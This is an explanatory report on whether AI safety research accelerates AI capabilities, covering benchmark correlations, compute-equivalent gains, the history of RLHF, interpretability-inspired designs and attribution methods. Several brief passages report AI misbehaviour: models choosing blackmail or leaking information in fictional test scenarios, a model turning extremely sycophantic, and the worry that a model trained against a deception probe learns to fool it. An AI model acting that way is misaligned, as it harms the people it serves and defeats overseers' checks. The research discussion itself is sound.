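The *Safetywashing* results are based on models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 3 and Qwen-1.5. Later studies suggest that the general pattern still holds, but individual correlations are less stable than they look.

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 with reliable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other tests of the same safety property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability benchmarks was strongly negative. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately.

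They also found that a benchmark's format influences which models do well on it, which is a problem for every study of this kind. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks with the same scoring format (such as multiple choice, or free answers graded by another AI model) were more likely to rank models alike than two benchmarks on the same subject. A multiple-choice safety test might therefore correlate with capability partly because most capability tests are also multiple choice.

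Wang and colleagues studied AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, and tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of their measures of capability was MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores when success on safe and unsafe records had equal weight, but only 0.16 when the scores counted just the safe records that a model correctly recognised as safe. The correlation for safe records alone had been 0.85 across the first nine models. They also initially found an apparent trade-off between recognising safe records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

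In a small sample, a single unusual model can greatly change the result. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a correlation between model size and harmful behaviour in three test environments. In one of them, leaving out a single model could reduce the correlation to 0.12.

More capable models don't reliably behave better. Wang and colleagues combined each model's results on MMLU and GPQA into one capability score. Models with higher scores did better on customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to choose blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding such behaviour). When the researchers expanded the fictional-scenario test from 21 models to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16, though the data were too uncertain to show that it had really changed. *PropensityBench* (2025),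 which measures how inclined AI agents are to behave unsafely, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's quality and its safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among both the most capable and the most vulnerable models in that study.

These results support Ren and colleagues' tentative distinction between tests of what a model knows about ethics, where scores tend to rise with capability, and tests of how it behaves, where they often don't. The results give much less support to any exact value for a capabilities correlation, so a researcher who reports one should also name the models and the scoring rule, and say how much the value changes when one developer's models are left out.

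### A correlation is not a paper's effect

A capabilities correlation is a property of a benchmark across a particular group of models. If a researcher raises a model's TruthfulQA score by ten points and all its capability scores stay the same, her project has no measurable capabilities externality, even though TruthfulQA has a capabilities correlation of 81.2%. Another researcher might make a model less sycophantic with a method that also greatly improves its coding. A before-and-after test would reveal the coding improvement, but the negative capabilities correlation for sycophancy would not.

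The correlation also doesn't show that capability caused the safety score. A rich developer can afford both a larger model and more safety training, so capability and safety scores may rise together even if neither affects the other. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who had made them. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and was close to zero on average.

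The correlation still helps researchers choose benchmarks and funders interpret reports. If a project raises scores on a benchmark that correlates closely with capability, the funder has more reason to ask for the before-and-after results.

### Converting a gain into computing power

A five-point gain on a mathematics test may be much harder to achieve than a five-point gain on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use training compute as a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute a developer would need to match an improvement without the method. To calculate it, a researcher would:

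1. train a model without the method, using an amount of compute *C*, and record its score;
2. train a model with the method, using the same *C*, and record the higher score;
3. estimate *C′*, the compute that an ordinary model would need to reach the higher score;
4. divide *C′* by *C*.

Both models should be trained as efficiently as possible, with a sensible balance between model size and training data. Otherwise the ordinary model will seem to need more compute than it does.

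Suppose an ordinary model needs 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to reach a certain score, and a model with the new method needs 0.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The compute-equivalent gain is 1.0/0.8, or 1.25. A developer could save a fifth of the compute, which would be an efficiency effect, or use the full amount to get a better model, which would be a capability effect. If the method instead needed 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the gain would be 0.8, and a gain below 1 is one way to express an alignment tax.

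The measured gain can depend on where the researcher starts. Suppose a developer uses the method, spends 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and gets a score that an ordinary model would reach only with 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The gain at that scale is 1.5. It would be lower for a smaller model, because the method helps more as models grow. Davidson and colleagues accept that the gain can be defined either by the extra compute the method replaces or by the compute it saves, and that the two definitions can give different results. Researchers should report which definition they use and the scale at which they measure the gain.

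Davidson and colleagues worked from published results, often with only two or three data points, and did not train models themselves. One of their examples is process-based feedback, in which people check every step of a model's reasoning instead of just the final answer. Researchers used this feedback to train a second model that picks the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. This raised the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with feedback on final answers alone. Using about 200 times more training compute had raised it by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, process-based feedback improved the success rate as much as using 200<sup>8/20</sup>, or about 8, times more training compute would.

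The figure can vary enormously between benchmarks. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned from human demonstrations and RLHF, Davidson and colleagues estimated:

- more than 3,900 for how often people preferred its answers;
- more than 130 on three language benchmarks, including TruthfulQA;
- no gain on many others.

They call the first figure "overly optimistic" because the training directly optimized for people's preferences. Someone who wanted to show that RLHF greatly accelerated AI could quote that figure, while a defender could quote the many benchmarks on which scores barely changed. A report should include the full range of effects, measured on tests that the researcher chose before seeing the results.

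A very high figure may only mean that extra compute hardly helps on a particular test. Suppose 100 times more compute raises a score from 50% to 51%, and a new method raises it from 50% to 52%. The same calculation gives a gain of 100<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000, for the new method. Davidson and colleagues encountered this problem with Minerva, a Google model trained further on scientific text. Their formula gave a gain of 1,200,000 on one mathematics benchmark when the model also took a majority vote among its own answers. They considered some of these estimates implausible.

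The measure also leaves out the cost of running the model. In one example, a model produced 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a second model chose the best. The gain was more than 26, but each answer cost about 200 times as much. A company serving millions of customers might never use such a method, but someone who needed a single correct answer might gladly pay for it.

### From small tests to large models

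Most safety researchers outside large companies work with small models, and a method's effect can change with model size. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason step by step before answering, usually helps larger models more. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, RLHF made small models somewhat less capable and large models more capable. A researcher who tested RLHF only on a small model would have reported an alignment tax and missed the capability gain a company would get by using it on a large one.

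Testing a method on models of several sizes is better than testing it on one. This can take little compute if the method is applied after the initial training. Davidson and colleagues found that the extra training for such methods typically used less than 1% of the original compute. A researcher could take a family of open models in four sizes, apply the method to each, and use the unmodified models to estimate how scores normally rise with compute. Methods that change the initial training are much harder to test because the researcher has to train every model from scratch.

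Even tests on four model sizes may not show what will happen in a model 100 times larger. The researcher can report whether the gain grows, shrinks or stays level over the range she tested, but should be cautious about extending the trend. Two methods used together can also have a smaller effect than their separate gains would suggest. Davidson and colleagues suspect this is common, so a funder shouldn't multiply the gains from ten projects to find their combined effect.

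### Effects that don't appear in the scores

Some safety projects don't change a model, so testing it before and after would show no capability gain. Suppose researchers build a tool that finds which training examples taught a model to lie, run it on an existing model, and publish the results. A year later, a developer uses the tool to find and discard the least useful half of its training data, and reaches the same scores with half the compute. The compute-equivalent gain is 2, but it appears in the developer's work, and perhaps only in its private records.

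The effect of an idea may be harder to trace than the effect of a tool. Researchers who read a paper on how models represent facts might design a better model two years later without remembering where the idea came from. Testing the original paper's model more thoroughly would not measure this effect, because the gain depends on what other people did next.

The scores also don't measure whether safety research led to earlier deployment. For example, one bank bought a customer-service model once researchers had nearly stopped it from leaking account details.

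## Which safety research is said to have sped up AI, and what does the record show?

Critics have blamed four kinds of safety research for speeding up AI: RLHF, interpretability, evaluations and, more recently, research done by AI agents. Judging each claim means asking what the researchers published, who used it, what gain anyone measured, and what would probably have happened without it.

This section grades the evidence as documented use, plausible influence or assertion. Use is documented when the users say they relied on the research, or when one company produced both the research and the product. Influence is plausible when the timing and content fit but nobody has separated it from other causes. Any other claim is an assertion, including careful guesses by people who were there.

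| Research | Did developers use it? | Did it raise capabilities? | Did it speed up AI overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Documented | Documented, mainly for people's preferences | Plausible, but the size is a guess |
| Interpretability as a source of new designs | Documented | Documented in small models | Assertion |
| Interpretability as a training tool | Documented by the company that built it | Documented for factual accuracy | Assertion |
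| Tests by safety researchers | Documented in at least one case | Plausible | Assertion |
| AI agents doing safety research | Documented | Plausible | Assertion |

### RLHF: from simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about training AI on human judgements in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He was most interested in how people could supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily evaluate. But most researchers he talked to thought that even RLHF, the simple version, would take too much expensive human effort. He wanted to get it working so that people would take its deeper problems seriously. He considered using simulated ratings, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that ratings from real people would be more convincing.

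Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of a model controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari game, and picked the better clip in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the first model then practised until the reward model scored it highly.

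That year Christiano also tried the method on a language model, but the results didn't look good enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving built a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some members began applying it to OpenAI's commercial models. Ryan Lowe eventually led this work, which resulted in InstructGPT in 2022.

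OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written, and then using RLHF, with contractors ranking the model's own answers. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it called the chatbot a sibling of InstructGPT and said it had trained both with the same methods. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to a Reuters story that a reader quoted under Christiano's post.

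The use of RLHF is well documented, but the size of the gain is less clear. A model trained with RLHF was preferred to one 135 times its size, but the training aimed directly at such preferences, and Davidson and colleagues found no gain on many other benchmarks.

The InstructGPT result also combines RLHF with the imitation that came before it, and Christiano thinks imitation works nearly as well on its own. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with a reward model, which allows a rough comparison. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Other commenters pointed out that the newer model may have had better data, which would exaggerate the effect of RLHF. They also noted that the older model had imitated the outputs human reviewers rated highest, so it had learned from human feedback in a looser sense, which would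 hide some of the effect.

### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Christiano published his post, was baffled by the claim that RLHF mattered little commercially. He wrote that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. He argued that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as roughly $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

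Christiano replied that the underlying models had improved a great deal between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users and had made it easy to try. People had not noticed how good language models had become, but would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. In his view, a chatbot that only imitated good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

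A few weeks later Habryka thought he had found a natural experiment. Microsoft had released a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, which became notorious for hostile replies. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation, without RLHF. Habryka called the result "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had made the difference between a product and a failure. Another commenter answered that Microsoft had probably just trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, and neither of those used RLHF either. The Bing chatbot also searched the web, so users could plant pages for it to find. Because it differed from other models in several ways, and Microsoft had not confirmed how it was trained, the episode is weak evidence for either side.

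One commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. That would explain why Christiano and Habryka disagree about RLHF. Side-by-side comparisons mostly test ordinary answers, whereas a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot worries about its worst ones. If the commenter is right, the main effect of RLHF was on deployment, and capability benchmarks would not have measured most of it.

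### From dollars to weeks

Habryka guessed that total AI investment was $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be 2–5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size, which he estimated would bring very capable AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year.

Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would do three to five times as much to speed up advanced AI as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of it would go to companies trying to build such systems. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much more intense. The two men ended up with these estimates:

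| Who estimated | What the estimate covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

The first estimate comes from a footnote that Christiano added long after he wrote the post. His guess, which he calls wild, is that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and 0.3% of four years is indeed about four days. He put himself among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10.

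Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which by his figures would mean at least four to eight weeks of acceleration. That is perhaps ten times Christiano's estimate for his own work. Much of the gap arises because Habryka counted the effect of a product that used RLHF, while Christiano counted only the difference he had made himself, since he expected that others would have done similar work later.

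Habryka also worried about effects that are hard to express in weeks. He expected a race between Microsoft and Google to bring in companies he considered less careful than the existing AI labs, and he thought their involvement would make regulation harder. Other commenters thought large companies might welcome regulation that burdened their smaller rivals, and that a sudden wave of impressive products might increase public support for limits on AI.

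### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have used RLHF or something equally good without prompting from safety researchers. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercialization.

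Habryka also said that no capabilities-focused lab apart from Anthropic had built its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT came out, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind had in fact described an RLHF chatbot, Sparrow, two months before ChatGPT, but Irving was one of its authors. The best-known early efforts all had links to the same small group. These links are the best evidence that the group made a difference, though they don't show how long anyone else would have taken once chatbots became valuable.

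One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, he was responsible for the gain in capabilities. Christiano answered that most science and engineering matters because it makes things happen sooner. That is a good reply, but it applies to capabilities as well as safety. If RLHF arrived two years early, safety researchers could study it and companies could sell it two years sooner.

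Christiano also conceded that safety researchers gained less from the early start than he had hoped. He had expected more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working on models of moderate size. His estimate of the scale needed was off by a factor of about 100, and most of the follow-up work succeeded only on models more capable than GPT-3. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked at a smaller scale. He considers this the best argument that his work had little impact.

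### Are incidental gains a small part of all progress?

Christiano also defends RLHF with the reasoning behind his 1% estimate. He argues that safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed up AI, so their accidental contribution should be small unless the details of a case show otherwise.

This is a reasonable starting point for a typical safety project, but people argue about RLHF because it was not typical. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) point out in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that a few findings have most of the impact. Suppose that 99 safety projects each bring capable AI forward by an hour and one brings it forward by eight weeks. The average is about 14 hours, which is a poor guide to any of the hundred. A funder could use Christiano's argument to avoid worrying about most grants, but would still need some way to notice the exception.

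Counting researchers also leaves out where they work. Christiano's colleagues were at a leading AI company, and by his account they had to build "significant infrastructure" for training large language models while OpenAI was developing GPT-2. He thinks the strongest case against his group's work is that people worried about safety helped train language models at all. A history of RLHF alone could miss that contribution, because engineers rarely publish papers about infrastructure.

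Later researchers still give RLHF some of the credit. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as critical to the success of large language models, citing both the 2017 paper and InstructGPT. It also says reinforcement learning has worked particularly well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. That kind of training doesn't need human preferences. RLHF may have encouraged it by showing that reinforcement learning could improve language models, but a citation doesn't establish that.

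### Induction heads and the search for a cheaper design

Most language models are transformers, whose attention heads use relevant parts of the earlier text to help predict the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a story mentions "Captain Okafor" and later uses the word "Captain" again, an induction head makes "Okafor" a more likely next word.

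*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how induction heads work in a small model. A head in an earlier layer adds information about "Captain" to the position of "Okafor", the word that follows it. When "Captain" comes up again, the induction head matches it to that information and copies "Okafor". When researchers disabled these heads, small models became worse at in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt to do a task. The heads also appear suddenly during training, just as in-context learning improves sharply. In larger models the mechanism is more complicated.

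*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this finding to investigate why state space models were worse than transformers at predicting language. The computation a transformer needs for attention grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead carry forward a running summary of the text and need much less computation on long documents. The paper tested models on two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a model has to recall what came after a special symbol. In associative recall, it has to remember several pairs and complete one of them. The researchers chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve them explains most of a transformer's in-context learning.

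| Two-layer model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| H3, the new design | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The two older state space models, Gated State Spaces and S4D, could not reliably store a word after a particular event or compare words across the text. The researchers designed H3 to do both. One part shifts recent inputs along so the model has access to what came just before, and another stores a word for as long as necessary. Multiplying the two lets the model check for a match.

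H3 also predicted real language better than older state space models did. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. On a large collection of web text, H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.0 for Gated State Spaces, 24.9 for another older state space model, and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers scored 19.6, one point better than the transformer. But a similar hybrid using Gated State Spaces scored 19.8, so H3's design accounts for only about 0.2 of that point. H3's three-point lead over Gated State Spaces without attention layers is stronger evidence for its design.

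Interpretability clearly influenced this work. Researchers who wrote two capabilities papers confirmed that induction heads had been a core motivation, according to Hobbhahn and Chan. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* notes that the acknowledgements for Hyena, a successor to H3, thank researchers who study the mechanisms of transformers and say the work would not have been possible without them and others. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, though. Associative recall, a test that was already known, also exposed a weakness in the older models, although the induction head task exposed a much larger one.

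The influence may have extended to *Mamba* (2023), by Albert Gu and H3's co-author Tri Dao, which describes a state space model that matched a strong transformer at language modelling. Gu and Dao trained a small version on sequences of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that it could solve the induction head task on sequences of up to about a million. They used the task to test their design but may have arrived at the design for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence of influence than the H3 paper provides.

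Commenting on the case study in 2023, Chan said he knew of no capability gain from interpretability that had lasted as models grew. By 2025 IBM and Nvidia were releasing language models that combined Mamba layers with attention, which weakens his comment somewhat. Research on induction heads is among the work that led to some commercial models, but nobody has estimated how much later those models would have appeared without it.

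Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits research on induction heads with improving state space models and lists other improvements from studying how models work, including a leading image classifier in 2013. Much of this research had nothing to do with safety, so not all of it counts as a capabilities externality. Potts, who is enthusiastic about interpretability, says he still can't point to a success story in safety. For instance, when one of OpenAI's models became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt.

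### What happens if interpretability succeeds?

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supports interpretability research. He thought it was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, but expected that to change. In his view, if researchers learn enough to make a real difference to safety, they will find serious capability improvements first, and will need to start working in private before then.

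Hobbhahn and Chan likewise think that the more useful an interpretability tool is for alignment, the more potential it probably has to raise capabilities. If so, the small gains so far are weak evidence about the future, because the tools may simply not have been good enough yet for either purpose. A reply to Soares's post gives another reason to expect change. Engineers have made most of their progress by trying many designs and keeping the ones that worked. As models become more expensive, so does that approach, which makes understanding how a model works more attractive.

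Another respondent accepts the speedup, and would rather have AI capabilities arrive six months sooner in a world where everyone can inspect their models than six months later in a world without the tools to do so. The respondent's reason is that tools get better when many people use them.

Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that researchers first show work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates, for example, whether the model is making something up. Hobbhahn and Chan consider probes relatively safe to publish because they think such tools have few consequences for how people design or train models. However, they worry that companies might start training models against tools for detecting deception, which would make the tools less useful as a check.

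By 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire was using probes in training. Prasad and colleagues tried to make Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT state fewer falsehoods. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's answers and estimates which are false. The model then keeps, withdraws or corrects each suspect claim. A second pair of probes grades its attempts, and reinforcement learning rewards the good ones. Each graded attempt costs about a ninetieth as much as it would with the original method, in which a larger model judged the claims using web searches.

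The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims. Training the model accounted for 10 percentage points of that reduction. Another 13 came from correcting particular claims, and 35 came from inserting those corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which kept it from making further mistakes. Scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, so the method has little or no capabilities externality by the usual before-and-after test. But customers will pay for a more accurate model, and Prasad and colleagues present the method as a way to train models on any task where checking answers is expensive. It could become a general training tool, although they have demonstrated it on only one problem.

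Goodfire says explicitly in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that it wants interpretability to improve both capabilities and safety. The essay gives the example of a model trained on mathematics problems written in the style of a pirate, which gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to use interpretability to see what each example would teach the model, then keep the mathematics and discard the pirate talk. It expects the same approach to help models learn from fewer examples and to keep unwanted values out of them. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, had long hoped for something similar. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he thought better tools might let people design AI systems deliberately instead of by trial and error.

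*Goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the objection that a model trained to satisfy a probe may learn to fool it, so that the unwanted behaviour would continue undetected. Goodfire responds by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, which training can't alter. It reports that the probe could still detect false claims in the trained model after billions of tokens of training, and it suggests using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. These results are encouraging for factual accuracy, but a model trying to deceive people might be a much harder case.

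### Tests that became targets

Developers use safety tests to decide whether a model needs more protection. For example, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company commitments to halt development if a worrying ability appears before the safeguards are ready. The same test becomes a development target if a developer changes training to raise the model's score.

A clear example is MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, when Hendrycks held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used MATH to train models that check each step of a solution. They added 4,500 of its 5,000 test problems to the training material and kept only 500 for testing. So a developer did train on a test that a safety funder had indirectly helped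 to pay for. But MATH had always been a test of mathematical ability, and OpenAI could have used other collections of problems or paid someone to write them, though this might have taken some extra time and money.

The evidence is weaker for most tests. Researchers wrote GPQA partly to study scalable oversight, and companies now quote GPQA scores when they launch models. Similarly, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could complete tasks lasting at least 16 hours. A company that advertises a score has a reason to try to raise it, but the advertisement doesn't show that the company trained for the test.

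A safety test might plausibly also raise capabilities when nobody trains on it. METR lists "full capability elicitation" among the common elements of company policies, meaning that evaluators try not to underestimate what a model can do. They may spend weeks finding the instructions and software tools that make it perform best. A product team in the same company could then use what they learned, which would be a side effect of doing the safety test properly.

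### AI agents that do research

An AI agent doing safety research might read some code, propose a change to how a model learns, run an experiment, and keep the change if a score improves. The procedure is the same whether the score measures honesty or programming ability. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, agents looked for training methods that would fix failures such as sycophancy. Similar agents could look for ways to improve a model's coding if they were given a coding score instead.

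Safety research and frontier model development require overlapping skills at every stage. Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering, which includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Safety researchers do much the same things on a smaller scale. AI systems have also become much better at this work. On one benchmark, they reproduced research results about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later.

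It is less clear that safety research is responsible for any of this. The agents are useful to safety teams mainly because capabilities researchers made them good at programming. A safety team might, for example, build software that lets hundreds of agents share results, and a capabilities team could adopt it. But capabilities teams have strong reasons to build such software themselves, so the safety team's counterfactual effect may be small.

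In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI company employees worried about the direction of AI development signed a letter. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the letter described frontier companies as close to fully automating AI research and development. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up.

In his second essay, in November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. In the passage Häggström quotes, Amodei calls the wait an experiment and "a first small step". He also proposes that all frontier companies wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and that a government agency be able to extend the period.

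Häggström considers two weeks hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if people lose control of AI after six more generations of models, the waits would add up to 84 days at most. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is more positive but estimates a shorter delay. In his group's model, keeping up the 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

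The pledge lets safety teams use a new model before capabilities teams do, which could give safety research a small head start. But the pledge restricts research according to the research's aim. During the two weeks, a safety team could use the new model to look for a better way to train honest assistants, and the resulting method might also make the assistants better at coding. Because the team's aim was honesty, the pledge as Amodei worded it would not prevent the work or stop colleagues from using the method immediately.

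## Can a capability gain be traced to particular research?

Christiano and Habryka drew different conclusions from the same history of RLHF. One thought ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by as little as a week, while the other thought it might be sixteen weeks. More history would not have settled their disagreement, because records can show who used a method and when, but not how much each input contributed to a gain or what would have happened otherwise.

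### Why credit is hard to assign

Capability gains are hard to trace partly because methods interact. A technique may do little for a small model but a lot for a large one, so part of the gain depends on both the technique and the extra computing power. If two techniques fix the same fault, whichever is added second will contribute little.

Different groups often make the same discovery within months of each other, and the benefits can take years to appear. About three years passed between the paper on induction heads and the commercial models from IBM and Nvidia that it influenced.

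Developers also keep their methods secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. He said the decision took some thought because the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A company that hesitates to publish one number per model is unlikely to publish a list of the techniques used to build each model.

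Some engineering work also gets counted as an increase in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, points out that engineers have to work hard just to keep ever faster chips busy. If a company uses the same share of its chips' theoretical speed as last year but has many more chips, an outsider will record a large increase in compute and no improvement in methods.

### One gain, several answers

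In an invented example, a safety team develops a training method that adds 2 points to a model's score on a reasoning test. Using ten times more compute without the method adds 10 points. Using both adds 20 points, because the method works better in larger models.

An engineer would probably start with an ablation, which means removing one component and measuring what is lost. Suppose a model improves by 20 points with a method and extra compute. Without the method, the gain is only 10 points, so the engineer credits the method with 10. Without the extra compute, the gain is only 2 points, so the engineer credits compute with 18. The two credits add up to 28 points because 8 of the points require both the method and the compute, and the engineer has counted them twice.

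The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this. It adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

| Order | Method adds | Compute adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method first | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Compute first | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The credits now add up to 20 because each contributor gets half of the eight shared points. This equal split is a fair convention, but the experiment doesn't show that it is correct.

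The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a contributor. If a second group had independently published the same method, removing either paper would change nothing, so an ablation would give each paper zero. The Shapley value would give each paper about 2.3 points and compute about 15.3, up from 14, even though the developer trained the same model.

The number of training runs needed to calculate Shapley values grows quickly with the number of contributors. For ten techniques, a developer would have to train a model with every possible combination, which is 1,024 runs. Researchers who apply Shapley values to AI progress therefore usually calculate them from a statistical model of the field.

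A funder who wants to know whether a grant sped up AI needs the counterfactual effect. If a rival would have found the method six months later, the developer's model is 10 points better during those six months than it would have been with compute alone. After that, the gain would have existed anyway, so the only lasting effect comes from what people did with the better model in the meantime, such as earning money or doing more research. The Shapley value can't measure acceleration because it would be 6 points whether the rival was six months or sixty years behind.

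The funder can, in principle, answer the first two questions by training models. But nobody can run an experiment to learn when the rival would have succeeded.

### Dividing progress between algorithms and compute

Researchers have tried to measure how much of AI's progress comes from better algorithms, meaning better ways of designing and training models, and how much comes from using more compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using published and new results on standard collections of text. They began with a known formula for a model's loss:

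*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the loss that would remain even if both were unlimited. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from results. Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year, as if better algorithms had made the model and the dataset larger. The rate of increase that best fits the results is their measure of algorithmic progress.

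"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the improvement in algorithms from 2014 to 2023 would equal the effect of using about 22,000 times more compute. Developers increased their actual compute about a millionfold over the same period. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison in the dataset shows a gain half that large.

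Because the formula is not a simple sum, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide up the improvement. They credit 60–95% of it to scaling, which means larger models and more data, and 5–40% to algorithms. The share depends heavily on which two models they compare:

| Earlier model | Later model | Credit to scaling | Credit to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
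| Recurrent network (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Recurrent networks read text one word at a time. The LSTM (long short-term memory), an improved recurrent network, was the leading design before the transformer. In the last row, the invention of the transformer gets no credit because the earlier model was already a transformer.

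Ho and colleagues warn that their approach can't reliably measure the effect of specific innovations. They estimated that the transformer, probably the most important innovation, was worth 7.2 times more compute, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. A typical safety paper has a far smaller effect, which this kind of analysis could not detect.

### Taking the improvements out again

Experiments are better suited to measuring the gain from individual methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with and without several widely used improvements, such as newer optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training). They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

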